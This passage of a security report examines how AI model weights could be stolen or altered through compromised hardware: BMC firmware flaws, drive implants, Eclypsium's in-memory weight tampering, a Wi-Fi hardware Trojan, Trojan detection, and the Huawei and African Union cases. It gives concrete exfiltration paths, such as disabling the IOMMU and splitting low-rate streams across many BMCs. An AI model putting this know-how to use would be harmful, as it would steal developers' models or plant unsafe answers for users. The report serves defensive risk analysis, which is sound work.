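Far more attackers could attempt this than could tamper with a delivery, because anyone who could send the BMC a web request could exploit CVE-2024-54085. Owners are supposed to make that difficult by keeping BMCs off the internet, but some do not. Censys, a company that scans the internet for exposed devices, included a picture of a MegaRAC control page that anyone could reach in its *July 2 Advisory*.

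### Supermicro's signature checks

Administrator access lasts only until the owner patches the flaw or changes the passwords. An intruder who wants to stay has to replace the BMC's firmware, and digital signatures are supposed to prevent that. The maker computes a short fingerprint of the genuine firmware and signs it with a secret key. Before installing an update, the BMC computes the update's fingerprint and checks it against the signature. If anyone has changed the firmware, the check should fail.

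Supermicro's check had a basic design mistake. The BMC relied on a table in the update file to determine which parts of the file the fingerprint covered, before it had verified the file. An attacker could move the genuine, signed code to an unused part of the file, change the table to point there, and put hostile code in the original location. The fingerprint still matched, so the BMC installed the update.

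Nvidia's security researchers found the original flaw, and Supermicro published a fix in January 2025. Researchers at Binarly, a firmware security company, then bypassed the fix and later its replacement. *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025) and *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026) describe the whole sequence, which the table sets out.

| Date | Flaw | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | CVE-2024-10237 | The original flaw in the signature check |
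| September 2025 | CVE-2025-7937 | A way around the fix for CVE-2024-10237 |
| September 2025 | CVE-2025-6198 | A similar mistake in other Supermicro products |
| January 2026 | CVE-2025-12006 | A way around the fix for CVE-2025-7937 |
| January 2026 | CVE-2025-12007 | A way around the fix for CVE-2025-6198 |

These flaws are less alarming on their own than the one in MegaRAC. Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* notes that an attacker must first have administrator access to the BMC or trick an administrator into installing the file. The Hacker News (2025) gave the two flaws from September 2025 medium severity scores of 6.6 and 6.4. CISA's assessments that month recorded no exploitation of either, according to MITRE's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* and GCVE (2025).

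The severity scores understate the danger of combining flaws, though. An attacker could use a flaw like MegaRAC's to get in without a password, then one like Supermicro's to stay permanently. The Supermicro flaws show that an attacker could have used a firmware file to achieve much the same result as the added chips in Bloomberg's disputed story, but they don't confirm that story.

CVE-2025-6198 also bypassed the root of trust, a stronger protection on some Supermicro boards that checks the firmware each time the BMC starts. Ivanov found that the root of trust on the board he tested checked only the bootloader, the first code to run. Nothing checked the kernel, the core of the BMC's operating system, so the altered kernel ran.

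Ivanov concluded that the January 2026 fixes finally work, but he noted that Supermicro was still signing firmware with the same secret keys. He also found that, on one of the two boards he examined, Supermicro had put the new check in an ordinary part of the BMC's software, where an intruder who already had full control of the BMC might bypass it. Repairing a single design mistake had taken more than a year and three rounds of patches, and an owner who installed every update promptly would still have been exposed for most of that time.

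### Firmware inside the drives

Drives also run firmware, on a controller that handles everything the server reads or writes. In February 2015 the Russian security company Kaspersky reported that a hacking group it called the Equation Group had a tool that could replace the firmware in drives from more than a dozen brands, including Seagate, Western Digital and Toshiba. Kaspersky did not name a country, but most outside experts have since identified the group with the NSA.

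The replacement firmware let the attackers' software survive when the owner formatted the drive and reinstalled the operating system. It also created a hidden storage area that only the attackers could open, where they could keep stolen data until they retrieved it. Kaspersky's researchers suggested that this area could hold a password captured as the computer started, which would let the attackers decrypt the rest of the drive later. The researchers found the tool on only a few victims' machines. Such firmware is hard to look for because most drives have a command for writing new firmware but none for reading it back.

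Compromised drive firmware is better suited to stealing training data than weights. Storage systems spread a large file over many drives, so one drive holds only scattered pieces, and pieces of a dataset are much more useful to a thief than pieces of a weights file. If the server encrypts data before sending it to the drive, malicious firmware can read only the encrypted version. A self-encrypting drive receives the data unencrypted, and its controller also handles the key, so its encryption offers no protection against someone who has changed the firmware.

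A drive has no network connection, which leaves a thief two ways to get the data out. The firmware can alter the operating system's start-up files as the server reads them, planting a program on the server, which does have a connection. Or somebody can collect the drive itself, perhaps when the owner returns it under warranty or sells it. Operators can prevent this by destroying old drives on site, though they then can't return or resell them. The hidden area would suit selected records or a key better than a whole dataset, because any space it uses reduces the drive's normal capacity.

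### Eclypsium's experiment on a running model

On 29 October 2026 Eclypsium published a study of what an attacker could do to a model through the equipment that runs it. Nvidia took part in the demonstration, according to Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026), and the researchers used an Nvidia computing platform. They remotely changed a model's weights, and the altered model gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. In a second test, the altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. 何 (2026) reports in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* that the attack took less than a minute and that users could not tell anything had happened.

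The attack works after operators have checked the model. They can verify a file of weights before loading it, but the model then runs from a copy in memory, which a sufficiently privileged component can still change. International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) quotes the study on this point.

Kalaycı (2026) writes in *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* that the attacker had to already control either the server's BMC or its data processing unit (DPU), and that certain protections had to be off. A DPU is a network card with its own processor and operating system that handles networking and encryption for the server. Another Eclypsium researcher, Stas Lyakhov, has described how to bypass the start-up checks on Nvidia's BlueField-3 DPU and use the card to attack the memory of the server it is meant to protect. Geller (2026) reports in *Hackers could poison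 AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* that the study rates the host machine as the easiest target because the model depends on so much other software there.

Nvidia replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory-access protections block this route. Eclypsium answered that such controls work only if operators configure and use them properly. Both companies have a commercial interest in the issue, since Eclypsium offers a platform that checks the firmware of GPUs, servers and BMCs in AI data centres, and Nvidia announced a new security platform of its own. But Nvidia had little reason to help exaggerate a weakness in its own equipment, and two independent hardware specialists whom CNN consulted found the results credible.

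The study is about altering models rather than stealing them, and the first news report on it, *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026), led with the dangerous answers. Altering a model is easier because the attacker changes some numbers in place and doesn't have to copy the weights out. Both attacks need much the same access, however, and Kalaycı notes that an attacker who controls the DPU can read the machine's memory as well as change it. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that a compromised component could reach readable weights on a server with its protections off, though it didn't test whether an attacker could transfer a terabyte of them out of the facility.

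### From a BMC to the weights

Suppose an attacker controls the baseboard management controller (BMC) of a server that a leading AI company uses to answer users' questions. The server has eight accelerators with 192 gigabytes of memory each, or about 1.5 terabytes, enough to hold an entire trillion-weight model at 8 bits per weight.

The attacker first has to get from the BMC into the server itself. Restarting the server from a hostile disk image is the crude method, and it works badly for theft because the restart clears the weights from memory and takes the server out of service, which somebody is likely to notice. The drives still contain data, but in a well-configured system the decryption key is on another machine, which releases it only to a server running approved software.

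An attacker would be less noticeable if they altered the UEFI firmware and waited for a planned restart. The server would then load the company's usual software and the model, with the attacker's code running underneath. This fails if the main processor correctly verifies the signature on its start-up firmware.

Some BMCs can also read the server's memory directly over its internal connections, without a restart. The main obstacle is the IOMMU, a part of the processor that limits which areas of memory each device may access. It is probably the most important setting on this attack path, and it is often off. Schneier (2026), in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, reports on a different attack that also needs the IOMMU disabled, and notes that this is the default in BIOS settings (the start-up firmware's settings). Operators have a reason to leave it off, since the IOMMU can slow direct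 transfers between accelerators. On many servers the BMC can also change BIOS settings, so an intruder might turn the IOMMU off and wait for the next restart.

Once hostile code has full control of the server's operating system, it can use the driver software that loads the weights into the accelerators to copy them back out. Confidential computing is designed to prevent this. Without it, an attacker at this stage faces few obstacles to copying the complete model.

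Getting the copy out is harder. The BMC's firmware chip is too small to store it. On the Supermicro boards that Ivanov studied, a firmware image can be at most 64 megabytes, and a terabyte is more than 15,000 times that. The BMC would have to pass the weights on as it received them. Sending a terabyte through a one-gigabit-per-second port takes a little over two hours, but a steady stream at full speed would be conspicuous because the management network normally carries short commands and temperature readings. Many such networks also have no route to the internet.

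A more patient attacker could spread the theft across many servers. The servers in a hall often all run the same firmware, so a flaw that compromises one BMC may compromise a thousand. If each BMC sent a different part of the model at one megabit per second, a thousand could move a terabyte in about two hours without any one of them looking busy. The combined traffic would still be visible where the management network connects to outside networks, so that connection is a better place to monitor than the individual servers. A storage key found in a server's memory would not stand out even there, because it fits in a single message that resembles ordinary management traffic.

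An attacker who compromised a DPU would avoid some of this difficulty. The DPU is already on the server's main network, where large transfers are normal, and the weights may reach the server through it. The traffic would still have to pass whatever gateway separates the cluster from the internet.

### Separate networks, signatures and roots of trust

Operators are usually advised to put BMCs on a separate network that only a few administrators can reach. This requires extra switches, cables and staff time, and large operators commonly do it already. It would have kept attackers on the internet from reaching the MegaRAC flaw, but not an attacker who had already broken into the server's operating system, because Redfish also accepts commands through an internal connection between the server and its BMC. Eclypsium warns that an attacker can use one compromised BMC to attack the others on the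 same management network, so operators also need to divide that network into small parts and block BMCs from contacting each other.

Signed firmware stops an attacker from installing code that the maker did not approve, provided the maker checks signatures correctly. Supermicro needed three attempts to do this. But the MegaRAC flaw was in genuine firmware, which would have passed even a perfect signature check. Eclypsium's product compares the firmware on each device with a database of more than 30 million known-good files. This should expose a version that the maker did not release but, like signing, can't reveal a mistake that nobody has found yet.

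With an independent root of trust, a suspect component no longer checks its own firmware. Caliptra, an open design that AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia introduced in 2022, is a small block of circuitry that chip makers can build into processors, accelerators and other data-centre chips. When the chip starts, Caliptra checks the first firmware to load and records fingerprints of what loads afterwards. It can then sign a statement of what the chip is running (attestation), so that another machine can withhold the decryption keys if something is wrong. Because the design is public, outsiders can look for mistakes like those Binarly found in Supermicro's closed code.

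Caliptra would make a permanent implant in a BMC much harder to hide, if the BMC chip included it and the operator acted on the results. It would do less against the attack in Eclypsium's experiment, which changed the model in memory after the start-up checks had finished. Buyers also have to trust that the manufacturer built the published design faithfully, since they can read the code but not easily inspect the circuit. Operators cannot add Caliptra to servers they already own, because it has to be built into the chip.

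## An experiment: a chip that leaks model weights over Wi-Fi

Signed firmware and roots of trust check the software a chip runs, but they can't reveal a malicious change to the circuit itself. Researchers have built such changes, called hardware Trojans, in the laboratory for years, mostly to leak encryption keys. In *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels*, Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues (2025) tried using one to leak something much larger, the weights of an entire AI model. Their Trojan, built at Sorbonne University in Paris, reads the weights inside the chip and hides them in the ordinary Wi-Fi traffic that the chip's own radio sends. A thief nearby can then collect them. One small circuit therefore gives the thief access to the chip, the weights in readable form and a way to send them out.

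### How the Trojan works

The target is a small device with an AI accelerator and a Wi-Fi radio on the same chip. Its owner loads a model, and the device runs it while communicating over Wi-Fi as usual. A thief with a modified receiver records the transmissions from up to 50 metres away indoors, or more than 100 metres outdoors. The thief never has to touch the device or query it.

Like any hardware Trojan, this one has a trigger and a payload. The trigger is the simplest possible, because it is always on. The Trojan sends the whole set of weights repeatedly, though a designer could make it wait for a particular input. The payload consists of a connection that carries the weights from the accelerator's memory to the radio, and a change to one block of the radio that hides them in the signal.

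Wi-Fi devices send data in frames. Each frame begins with a preamble, a fixed pattern that receivers use to detect the frame and adjust to its strength and timing. The first part of the preamble consists of 12 tones of equal strength. The Trojan uses eight of them to carry the eight bits of one byte. It weakens a tone by 15 per cent to send a 1 and leaves it unchanged to send a 0. The other four tones stay at full strength, so the thief's receiver can compare each of the eight with the average of those four. An ordinary receiver discards this part of the preamble once it has detected the frame.

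The researchers chose a dip of 15 per cent by experiment. A deeper dip is easier for the thief to read, but at 20 per cent the ordinary receiver began to make more errors. At 15 per cent, its error rate was the same as with a clean device.

The Trojan stores 256 ready-made altered preambles, one for every possible byte, instead of calculating each one. This kept the circuit small, with the radio's logic growing by about 1 per cent, from 35,751 units to 36,104. The researchers saw no appreciable change in power consumption.

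Barbaza and colleagues assume the attacker is the company that designs the chip, the factory that makes it, or someone who hires either of them. The Trojan needs a new connection between two separate parts of the chip, so an attacker who intercepts the finished device can't add it without replacing the chip.

### Speed and errors

At 54 megabits per second, sending a full frame of 1,500 bytes and receiving the acknowledgement takes about 322 microseconds, including the pauses that the Wi-Fi standard requires. Each frame leaks one byte:

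1 byte / 322 microseconds ≈ 3,105 bytes per second

The table gives the resulting times for the experiment's models, which recognise handwritten digits, objects or gestures. The last column multiplies these times by nine to allow for the repetitions that a poor signal can require.

| Model | Size | One pass | Nine passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, 8-bit | 61 kilobytes | 20 seconds | 3 minutes |
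| LeNet-5, 32-bit | 247 kilobytes | 79 seconds | 12 minutes |
| YOLO11n | 10.5 megabytes | 56 minutes | 8.4 hours |
| Gesture recognition network | 17.0 megabytes | 1 hour 31 minutes | 13.7 hours |
| MobileNetV3-Large | 21.9 megabytes | 1 hour 58 minutes | 17.7 hours |

These times assume that the device continuously transmits full-length frames. Shorter frames would speed up the leak, and the leak pauses whenever the device has nothing to send.

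Radio reception is imperfect, so some of the stolen bits arrive wrong. With a strong signal, fewer than one bit in 100 million was wrong, and every stolen model worked as well as the original after one pass. With the weakest signal that still supports fast Wi-Fi, about seven bits in 10,000 were wrong, or roughly 120,000 of the 175 million bits in MobileNetV3-Large. At that error rate, the accuracy of every model except the 8-bit LeNet-5 dropped sharply, because one wrong bit in the exponent of a 32-bit number can make a weight enormously larger or smaller.

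The thief can repair this by collecting several copies and taking a majority vote on each bit. If each copy gets a bit wrong with probability *p*, and the errors are independent, then

probability that a vote of three copies is wrong ≈ 3*p*²

When *p* is seven in 10,000, this is about 1.5 in a million. Barbaza and colleagues found that three copies brought the error rate below one in 100,000, enough for the 32-bit LeNet-5, and nine copies brought it below one in 100 million, enough for all the models. A thief with a weak signal therefore needs more time but can still steal the weights.

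### What the experiment left out

The circuit board in the experiment had no AI accelerator because its programmable chip was too small for one, so the researchers supplied the weights from outside. They tested the radio half of the payload thoroughly but not the connection from an accelerator's memory, and the 1 per cent figure covers only the radio.

The researchers argue that this makes no difference, because every accelerator keeps weights in on-chip memory and the Trojan only has to read them. That is convincing for a model small enough to fit on the chip, but larger models don't fit. Warnecke, Speith and colleagues point out in *Evil from Within* that an accelerator typically receives a model's parameters in a stream, with access to only excerpts at any moment and no information about which part of the model they belong to. A Trojan in such a chip would have to capture the pieces as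 they arrived and give the thief some way to put them in order.

The thief in the experiment also knew the model's architecture, including the number and type of its layers and how they connect. MobileNetV3's architecture is public, but a closed model's usually isn't.

### From 22 megabytes to a terabyte

At 3,105 bytes per second, leaking a terabyte takes a little over ten years in a single pass and 92 years in nine passes, so one chip of this kind is no threat to a leading model. But if 1,000 chips each leaked a different thousandth of the data, a single pass would take under four days, and nine passes about a month.

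That calculation assumes the 1,000 chips can all transmit at once. Wi-Fi devices within range of each other take turns on a channel, so 1,000 chips on the same channel in one building would together send hardly more frames than one chip. The thief would need chips in many places and a receiver near each. This might work for stealing a company's model that runs on phones or in cars, but those models are much smaller than a terabyte. A single phone transmitting continuously would leak a 4-gigabyte model in about 15 days.

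Accelerators in data centres have no radio, so a Trojan in one would need another way to send data out. The most obvious is the network traffic that the servers already send. *AI-Enabled Covert Channel Detection in RF Receiver Architectures* (Abdelazim, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues, 2026) lists an earlier Trojan that hid data in the timing of Wi-Fi packets, and an attacker could in principle do the same over a cable. This would be difficult from an accelerator, because it passes its results to a processor or a network card, which controls when the packets are sent. The attacker might need to compromise the network card too, and to have something outside the building to read the timing.

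Hidden channels also need a lot of ordinary traffic to hide in. The Sorbonne Trojan adds one byte to a frame that carries up to 1,500, so at that ratio a terabyte of weights would need 1,500 terabytes of legitimate traffic. Even a chatbot that sent out a terabyte of answers a day, a huge amount of text, would take about four years to send that much. An egress limit would not count the hidden data, but limiting the ordinary traffic would slow the theft too.

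Like other slow channels, the Sorbonne channel could leak an encryption key much more easily than model weights. It could send a 256-bit key in 32 frames, or about a hundredth of a second. Even an older Trojan that leaked 2.5 bits per second by varying the strength of a radio's signal could send one in under two minutes. In a data centre, a Trojan with a slow channel is therefore a more plausible threat to keys than to weights.

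### Trojans that alter a model's answers

Most research on Trojans in AI accelerators concerns changing what a model does rather than stealing its weights. Warnecke and colleagues put a Trojan into a commercial accelerator design from Xilinx, adding 0.24 per cent to the circuit. It replaced 30 of a model's parameters as they entered the chip, so that the model read a stop sign bearing a certain pattern as a right-of-way sign. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) split the attack between a slightly altered model and a Trojan that forces a wrong answer, and needed as little as 0.01 per cent more circuitry. *FINN-Tro* (Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut, 2026) inserted a Trojan through the software that generates an accelerator's design, and cut a digit-recognition model's accuracy from 93 to 10 per cent.

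As in Eclypsium's experiment, these Trojans do their harm inside the machine, and none of them sends weights out. Warnecke and colleagues' attacker must already have a copy of the model to work out which parameters to replace. HAMLOCK considers only custom accelerators for small devices, not the general-purpose GPUs that run most large models.

### Comparing a chip with its design files

The most direct way to find a Trojan is to look at the circuit. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Kison and colleagues tested how well this works on four real chips from successive manufacturing generations. They ground and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip and photographed its lowest layer with an electron microscope. This layer contains the standard cells, the small ready-made blocks that engineers use to build logic. Software then compared each cell in the pictures with the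 corresponding cell in the design file.

The researchers couldn't add Trojans to finished chips, so one member of the team secretly made ten changes to each chip's design file. The others then had to find where the files and chips differed. They found 37 of the 40 changes among 3.4 million cells. The three they missed were all on the newest chip, where one cell had been replaced by another. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* says a single speck of dust or a hair could hide a whole row of cells on that chip.

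Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the same pictures with a better method in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*. They compared the positions of the vias, the tiny vertical connections that appear as bright dots in each cell, and averaged many examples of a cell to remove noise. The method found all the replaced cells, but it raised thousands of false alarms on one chip where bright blemishes looked like vias. The table shows both results, with the number of false alarms in brackets.

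| Chip generation | Cells | Added cells found | Replaced cells found by Puschner and colleagues | Replaced cells found by Dorschel and colleagues | Time to photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nanometres | 453,850 | 4 of 4 (0) | 6 of 6 (136) | 6 of 6 (30) | 34 hours |
| 65 nanometres | 571,060 | 4 of 4 (0) | 6 of 6 (6) | 6 of 6 (over 5,000) | 23 hours |
| 40 nanometres | 917,819 | 4 of 4 (4) | 6 of 6 (11) | 6 of 6 (16) | 53 hours |
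| 28 nanometres | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 (17) | 3 of 6 (343) | 6 of 6 (91) | 36 hours |

The second analysis also found a problem that better microscopes may not solve. On three of the four chips, some cells with different functions had identical patterns of vias. The newest chip had five such pairs, and in most of them the two cells had opposite functions, such as passing a signal on unchanged and inverting it. Dorschel and colleagues used two of these swaps to design a version of a small open-source processor that treats every program as fully privileged. They never manufactured it, but the swaps would not have been visible in the pictures. Designers can prevent such swaps by leaving the indistinguishable cells out of a design, which made the newest one only 0.013 per cent larger.

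Results from real chips suggest that visual inspection would easily find the Sorbonne Trojan, at least if the factory inserted it, although Barbaza and colleagues thought their Trojan was too small for that. Puschner and colleagues found every cell that wasn't in the design file, and the Trojan would add many such cells, along with a new connection across the chip. But their method assumes that the original design is clean. If the designer is the attacker, the design file contains the Trojan and matches the chip.

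The time required is a more serious obstacle for AI hardware. The newest chip in the test took 36 hours to photograph, for an area of less than one square millimetre. The largest AI accelerators measure about 800 square millimetres, so one would take more than three years at that rate on a single microscope. Their features are also much finer than 28 nanometres and would need sharper pictures. A well-funded inspector could use more and faster microscopes, but would still destroy every chip examined.

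A clean result for one chip also doesn't clear the rest of the batch. The factory could put a Trojan into only some of the chips, a scenario from *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning on Quantum Diamond Microscope Magnetic Field Images* (2022). If a fraction *f* of the chips carry the Trojan and an inspector destroys *n* of them at random, then

probability of missing it = (1 − *f*)ⁿ

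If 5 per cent of the chips contain a Trojan, an inspector who destroys ten has a 60 per cent chance of missing it, and would need to destroy 59 to reduce that chance below 5 per cent. A thief who alters so few chips gets only the parts of a model that those chips hold. But in a large fleet running many copies of the same model, 5 per cent of the chips could still hold every part of it between them.

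Designers can try to leave a dishonest factory less room to insert a Trojan. In a contest reported in *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, 23 chip designers in four teams hardened layouts for a 7-nanometre process while three experts tried to insert Trojans. Even the best layouts still had some exploitable weakness.

### Testing a chip without opening it

Logic testing feeds a chip many inputs and checks its outputs. Since most Trojans stay dormant, testers use software to generate inputs that exercise rarely used parts of the circuit. The Sorbonne Trojan is never dormant, and the accelerator's outputs remain correct, so the chip would pass a test that looks for wrong outputs. Generating good tests also requires a detailed model of the circuit, which the maker seldom gives to customers.

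Another approach, side-channel fingerprinting, measures a chip's power draw, radio emissions, timing or temperature and compares them with those of chips known to be clean. It doesn't damage the chip, so an inspector could test every one, but it can miss small Trojans. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) puts the usual detection limit at a Trojan 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the original design. The Sorbonne circuit, at 1 per cent of a simple radio, is well above that limit. But on an accelerator with 50 billion transistors, even the lower end of the range is 5 million transistors, far more than a circuit of this kind should need.

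Tracking information flow is probably the best way to detect a Trojan that steals weights. An engineer labels the weights as secret in the chip's source code, and software traces everywhere they can go. This would reveal a path from the weight memory to the part of the radio that makes preambles, however small the circuit. The method checks only the design, so it can catch a path added by a dishonest supplier or employee, but not one added later by the factory.

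### AI-based detectors

Several recent detectors use machine learning to look for Trojans in a design before manufacture. *SALTY* (Mahfuz, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2025) analyses the netlist, a list of a circuit's gates and the wires between them. On 16 standard test circuits, its detector found 98.5 per cent of the wires belonging to Trojans and wrongly flagged 1.9 per cent of the others. At that rate, an engineer would have about 19,000 false alarms to check in a design with a million harmless wires.

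*TrojanLoC* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to read the chip's source code and reported a score of 0.99 out of 1 for telling infected designs from clean ones. The test was fairly easy, because about four in five of the designs contained a Trojan and the same model, GPT-4.1, had written the Trojans in both the training and the test data. The detector may partly have learned to recognise that model's coding style. *TrojanGYM* (Sreekumar, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed that detectors trained on small, familiar collections miss many new Trojans, including up to 69 per cent of those written by language models.

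Some newer methods, such as the one in *Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans* (2026), don't need a clean chip for comparison, but they still need the netlist.

Abdelazim and colleagues, who work in the same laboratory as Barbaza, look for the leak instead of the circuit. They trained a small neural network to recognise hidden channels in the raw signal that a Wi-Fi receiver picks up. Its accuracy was over 97 per cent with a good signal. The training data included a fainter version of the Sorbonne channel, with a dip of 10 per cent instead of 15. At 3,000 frames a second, a 3 per cent error rate means about 90 wrong verdicts a second, so a practical monitor would have to base each verdict on many frames.

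The two Sorbonne papers disagree somewhat about how far to trust this approach. Abdelazim and colleagues expect it to handle even undocumented channels, while Barbaza and colleagues warn that it becomes unreliable against a channel missing from the training data. The second view is safer, because the network was tested only on the four kinds of channel it had trained on. One useful rule from the experiment is to keep any monitor off the suspect chip, because an attacker who can add a Trojan to a chip can also disable the alarm on it.

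### Why the buyer is worst placed

Most of these methods compare a chip with something the inspector already trusts. Companies such as Nvidia and AMD design their chips and pay others to manufacture them, so they have the files needed to check the factory's work, but their customers usually don't.

| Method | What it needs | Designer checking the factory | Buyer of the finished chip |
|---|---|---|---|
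| Imaging | Clean design files and chips to destroy | Possible, but slow and costly | Only with files from an honest designer |
| Logic testing | A detailed model of the circuit | Possible, but misses Trojans that leave answers correct | Only basic tests |
| Side-channel fingerprinting | Chips known to be clean | Possible for larger Trojans | No reliable reference |
| Tracking information flow | The chip's source code | Cannot find what the factory added | No access to the code |
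| Monitoring what leaves the chip | Separate equipment and some idea of the channel | Possible | Possible |

Comparing several chips with each other helps a buyer only if some of them are clean. If the designer is the suspect, having the design files isn't enough either, because, as Warnecke and colleagues note, there is no clean version to compare against. The inspector would have to work out what the entire circuit does and decide whether each part has a legitimate purpose.

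An AI developer that designs its own accelerators, as Google does, is in a better position than one that buys or rents them, though it still has to trust the design blocks it licenses from other companies. Other developers can monitor what their chips send out or, with enough bargaining power, demand to see how the maker built them.

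## Huawei network equipment and the British inspections

Huawei, a Chinese company, made equipment that carried much of Britain's phone and internet traffic. For more than a decade, specialists with high security clearances read Huawei's source code and tested its products in a laboratory that the company owned. This gave Britain access that most equipment buyers lack. The specialists found hundreds of flaws a year and reported no backdoor, but for most of that time they could not be sure that the code they were reading was the code running on British networks.

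### The evaluation centre in Banbury

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 under an agreement between Huawei and the British government. Huawei owned the centre, but it took direction from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, according to ITPro's *Huawei kit contained flaws of 'national significance', NCSC reports*.

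According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019), the centre had 38 staff at the end of 2018. All of them needed the same clearance as members of the intelligence services, and one recruit who failed the vetting had to leave. The NCSC alone decided which products mattered to national security. The government set up the oversight board in 2014, with the head of the NCSC as chair, a Huawei executive as deputy, and senior people from government and the telecoms operators as members.

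The inspectors worked for Huawei, which gave them a conflict of interest. The board therefore hired the accountants Ernst & Young every year to check that Huawei's headquarters was not interfering with the centre's budget, hiring or reports. The audits found only small problems. In 2020, for example, Huawei was late with six of the nine hardware deliveries the centre had requested, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021). The NCSC, not the auditors, assessed the centre's technical work and called it world-class.

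Huawei let the centre hold its source code. The centre's staff also built copies of operators' networks to test equipment in realistic conditions. In 2018 they completed 39 evaluations of single products and three of larger systems. They aimed to examine every relevant product at least once every two years.

### Poor engineering

The worst published findings concern a 4G base station. The inspectors compared two major versions of its software, and Huawei had intended the later one to include all its security improvements. The earlier version contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a free library that many products use to encrypt connections, and 304 partial copies. The later one had only six complete copies, but it still appeared to contain ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating from 2006.

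The inspectors also searched for functions that copy data without checking that it fits in the space available, a well-known weakness that attackers can use to take control of a device. Huawei's own rules prohibited these functions, but on a circuit board that handled traffic from untrusted sources, about 11 per cent of the calls to one family of copying functions used the unsafe kind. Some programmers had given an unsafe function a safe-sounding name, so a reviewer could easily miss it. The HCSEC Oversight Board suspected that developers might be hiding bad practice instead of fixing it.

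Huawei accepted the criticism and promised to spend $2 billion over five years on better engineering. The HCSEC Oversight Board replied that this was a budget for activities that nobody had yet specified. ITPro reported that in 2019 the inspectors found a flaw "of national significance", which Huawei fixed before anyone could exploit it. Huawei fixed every vulnerability the centre reported in 2020 and rewrote some of its worst code, but the board saw no overall improvement in quality that year.

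### Builds the inspectors could not reproduce

A router runs a binary, a file of machine instructions that programmers build from source code with a set of tools. If the binary was built from different source code than the code inspectors read, finding no flaws in that code is no evidence that the router has none.

The NCSC responded with a test it called binary equivalence. The inspectors would build a product themselves in Banbury and compare the result with the version Huawei had released from China. The two files could differ, but someone had to be able to explain every difference.

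As of 2018, the inspectors had managed a repeatable build of only one of the four products Huawei had submitted, a piece of broadband equipment. No British operator could install that version because it did not work with the rest of their networks. The inspectors traced the trouble to the way Huawei built its software. Its build machines contained leftovers from earlier jobs. Some of its tools were long out of date, and some could produce different output from the same input. Components with the same version number had different contents. These faults would make a malicious addition hard to distinguish from an accident.

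The NCSC first demanded in 2010 that Huawei keep proper track of its code and tools, and in 2016 Huawei rejected a critical report from the centre on the subject. By the end of 2020, Huawei had produced eight builds that passed the test and had promised to do the same for every official release it sold to British carriers. It is therefore realistic to demand reproducible builds from a supplier, though Britain took ten years to get them from Huawei.

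Passing the test proves only that the inspectors have the right source code, not that the code or the chips are clean.

### What the board concluded about the Chinese state

Until 2017 the oversight board assured the government that the centre's work had sufficiently reduced the risks from Huawei. The 2018 report was the first in which the board could not give that assurance (Telecoms Tech News, 2019). From then on it offered only "limited assurance", citing bad engineering.

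According to the 2019 report, the NCSC did not believe that the defects it had identified were "a result of Chinese state interference". This judgement applied only to those defects. The board did not certify that Huawei's equipment was free of backdoors, and no inspection of this kind could have justified doing so.

The inspectors reported no backdoor. They could find hundreds of flaws a year, so they would probably have noticed a crude backdoor, such as a secret password. They might have reported a subtler one as a bug, which Huawei would then have had to fix. The inspections made the equipment safer whether or not the flaws were deliberate, which is a better argument for them than anything they could establish about Huawei's intentions.

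An AI developer could not easily copy this arrangement. It would need dozens of vetted specialists, a supplier willing to hand over its source code, and probably government backing. Even then, it would get only limited assurance about one company's products.

### The African Union headquarters

The nearest public parallel to stealing model weights through supplied equipment is an allegation about the African Union (AU) headquarters in Addis Ababa. China paid for the $200 million building, which opened in 2012. In January 2018 the French newspaper Le Monde reported that data had been leaking from it for five years.

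*China bugged the African Union headquarters between 2012-2017* (Opalo, 2018) translates the main passages. In January 2017 the AU's small computer unit noticed that its servers were extremely busy between midnight and 2 am, when the offices were empty. A technician found that the AU's internal data was going to servers in Shanghai every night. The AU then replaced its servers, and its technicians removed hidden microphones from desks and walls, according to a summary of the report in CCDCOE's *African Union headquarters hack (2018)*.

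Quartz's *China “gifted” the African Union a headquarters building and then allegedly bugged* reported that China's ambassador to the AU called the story "absurd". The AU dismissed it too, according to South China Morning Post's *Did china bug headquarters it built for African Union*. An alleged victim's denial deserves some weight, but the AU had diplomatic reasons not to accuse the country that had paid for its building. Le Monde's anonymous sources inside the organisation gave an account specific enough to be credible, but it is still an allegation.

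New America's *What’s the Deal with Huawei and This African Union Headquarters Hack?* (2019) explains that Huawei was linked to the case because it had supplied most of the computer systems in the African Union's headquarters. That does not establish that its equipment provided the access. Someone who installed or maintained the systems, or an outside hacker with a stolen password, could have set up the transfers.

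If the story is true, the thieves could read the files on the servers and send them out, so encrypting the traffic would not have stopped them. A connection running at 100 megabits per second for two hours a night moves 90 gigabytes, enough to take a terabyte of weights in about 11 nights. The transfers reportedly ended because one employee looked at a traffic pattern that had been there for years. An alarm on unusual outbound traffic could have raised the same suspicion in the first week, and an egress limit might have prevented most of the theft.

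### Salt Typhoon

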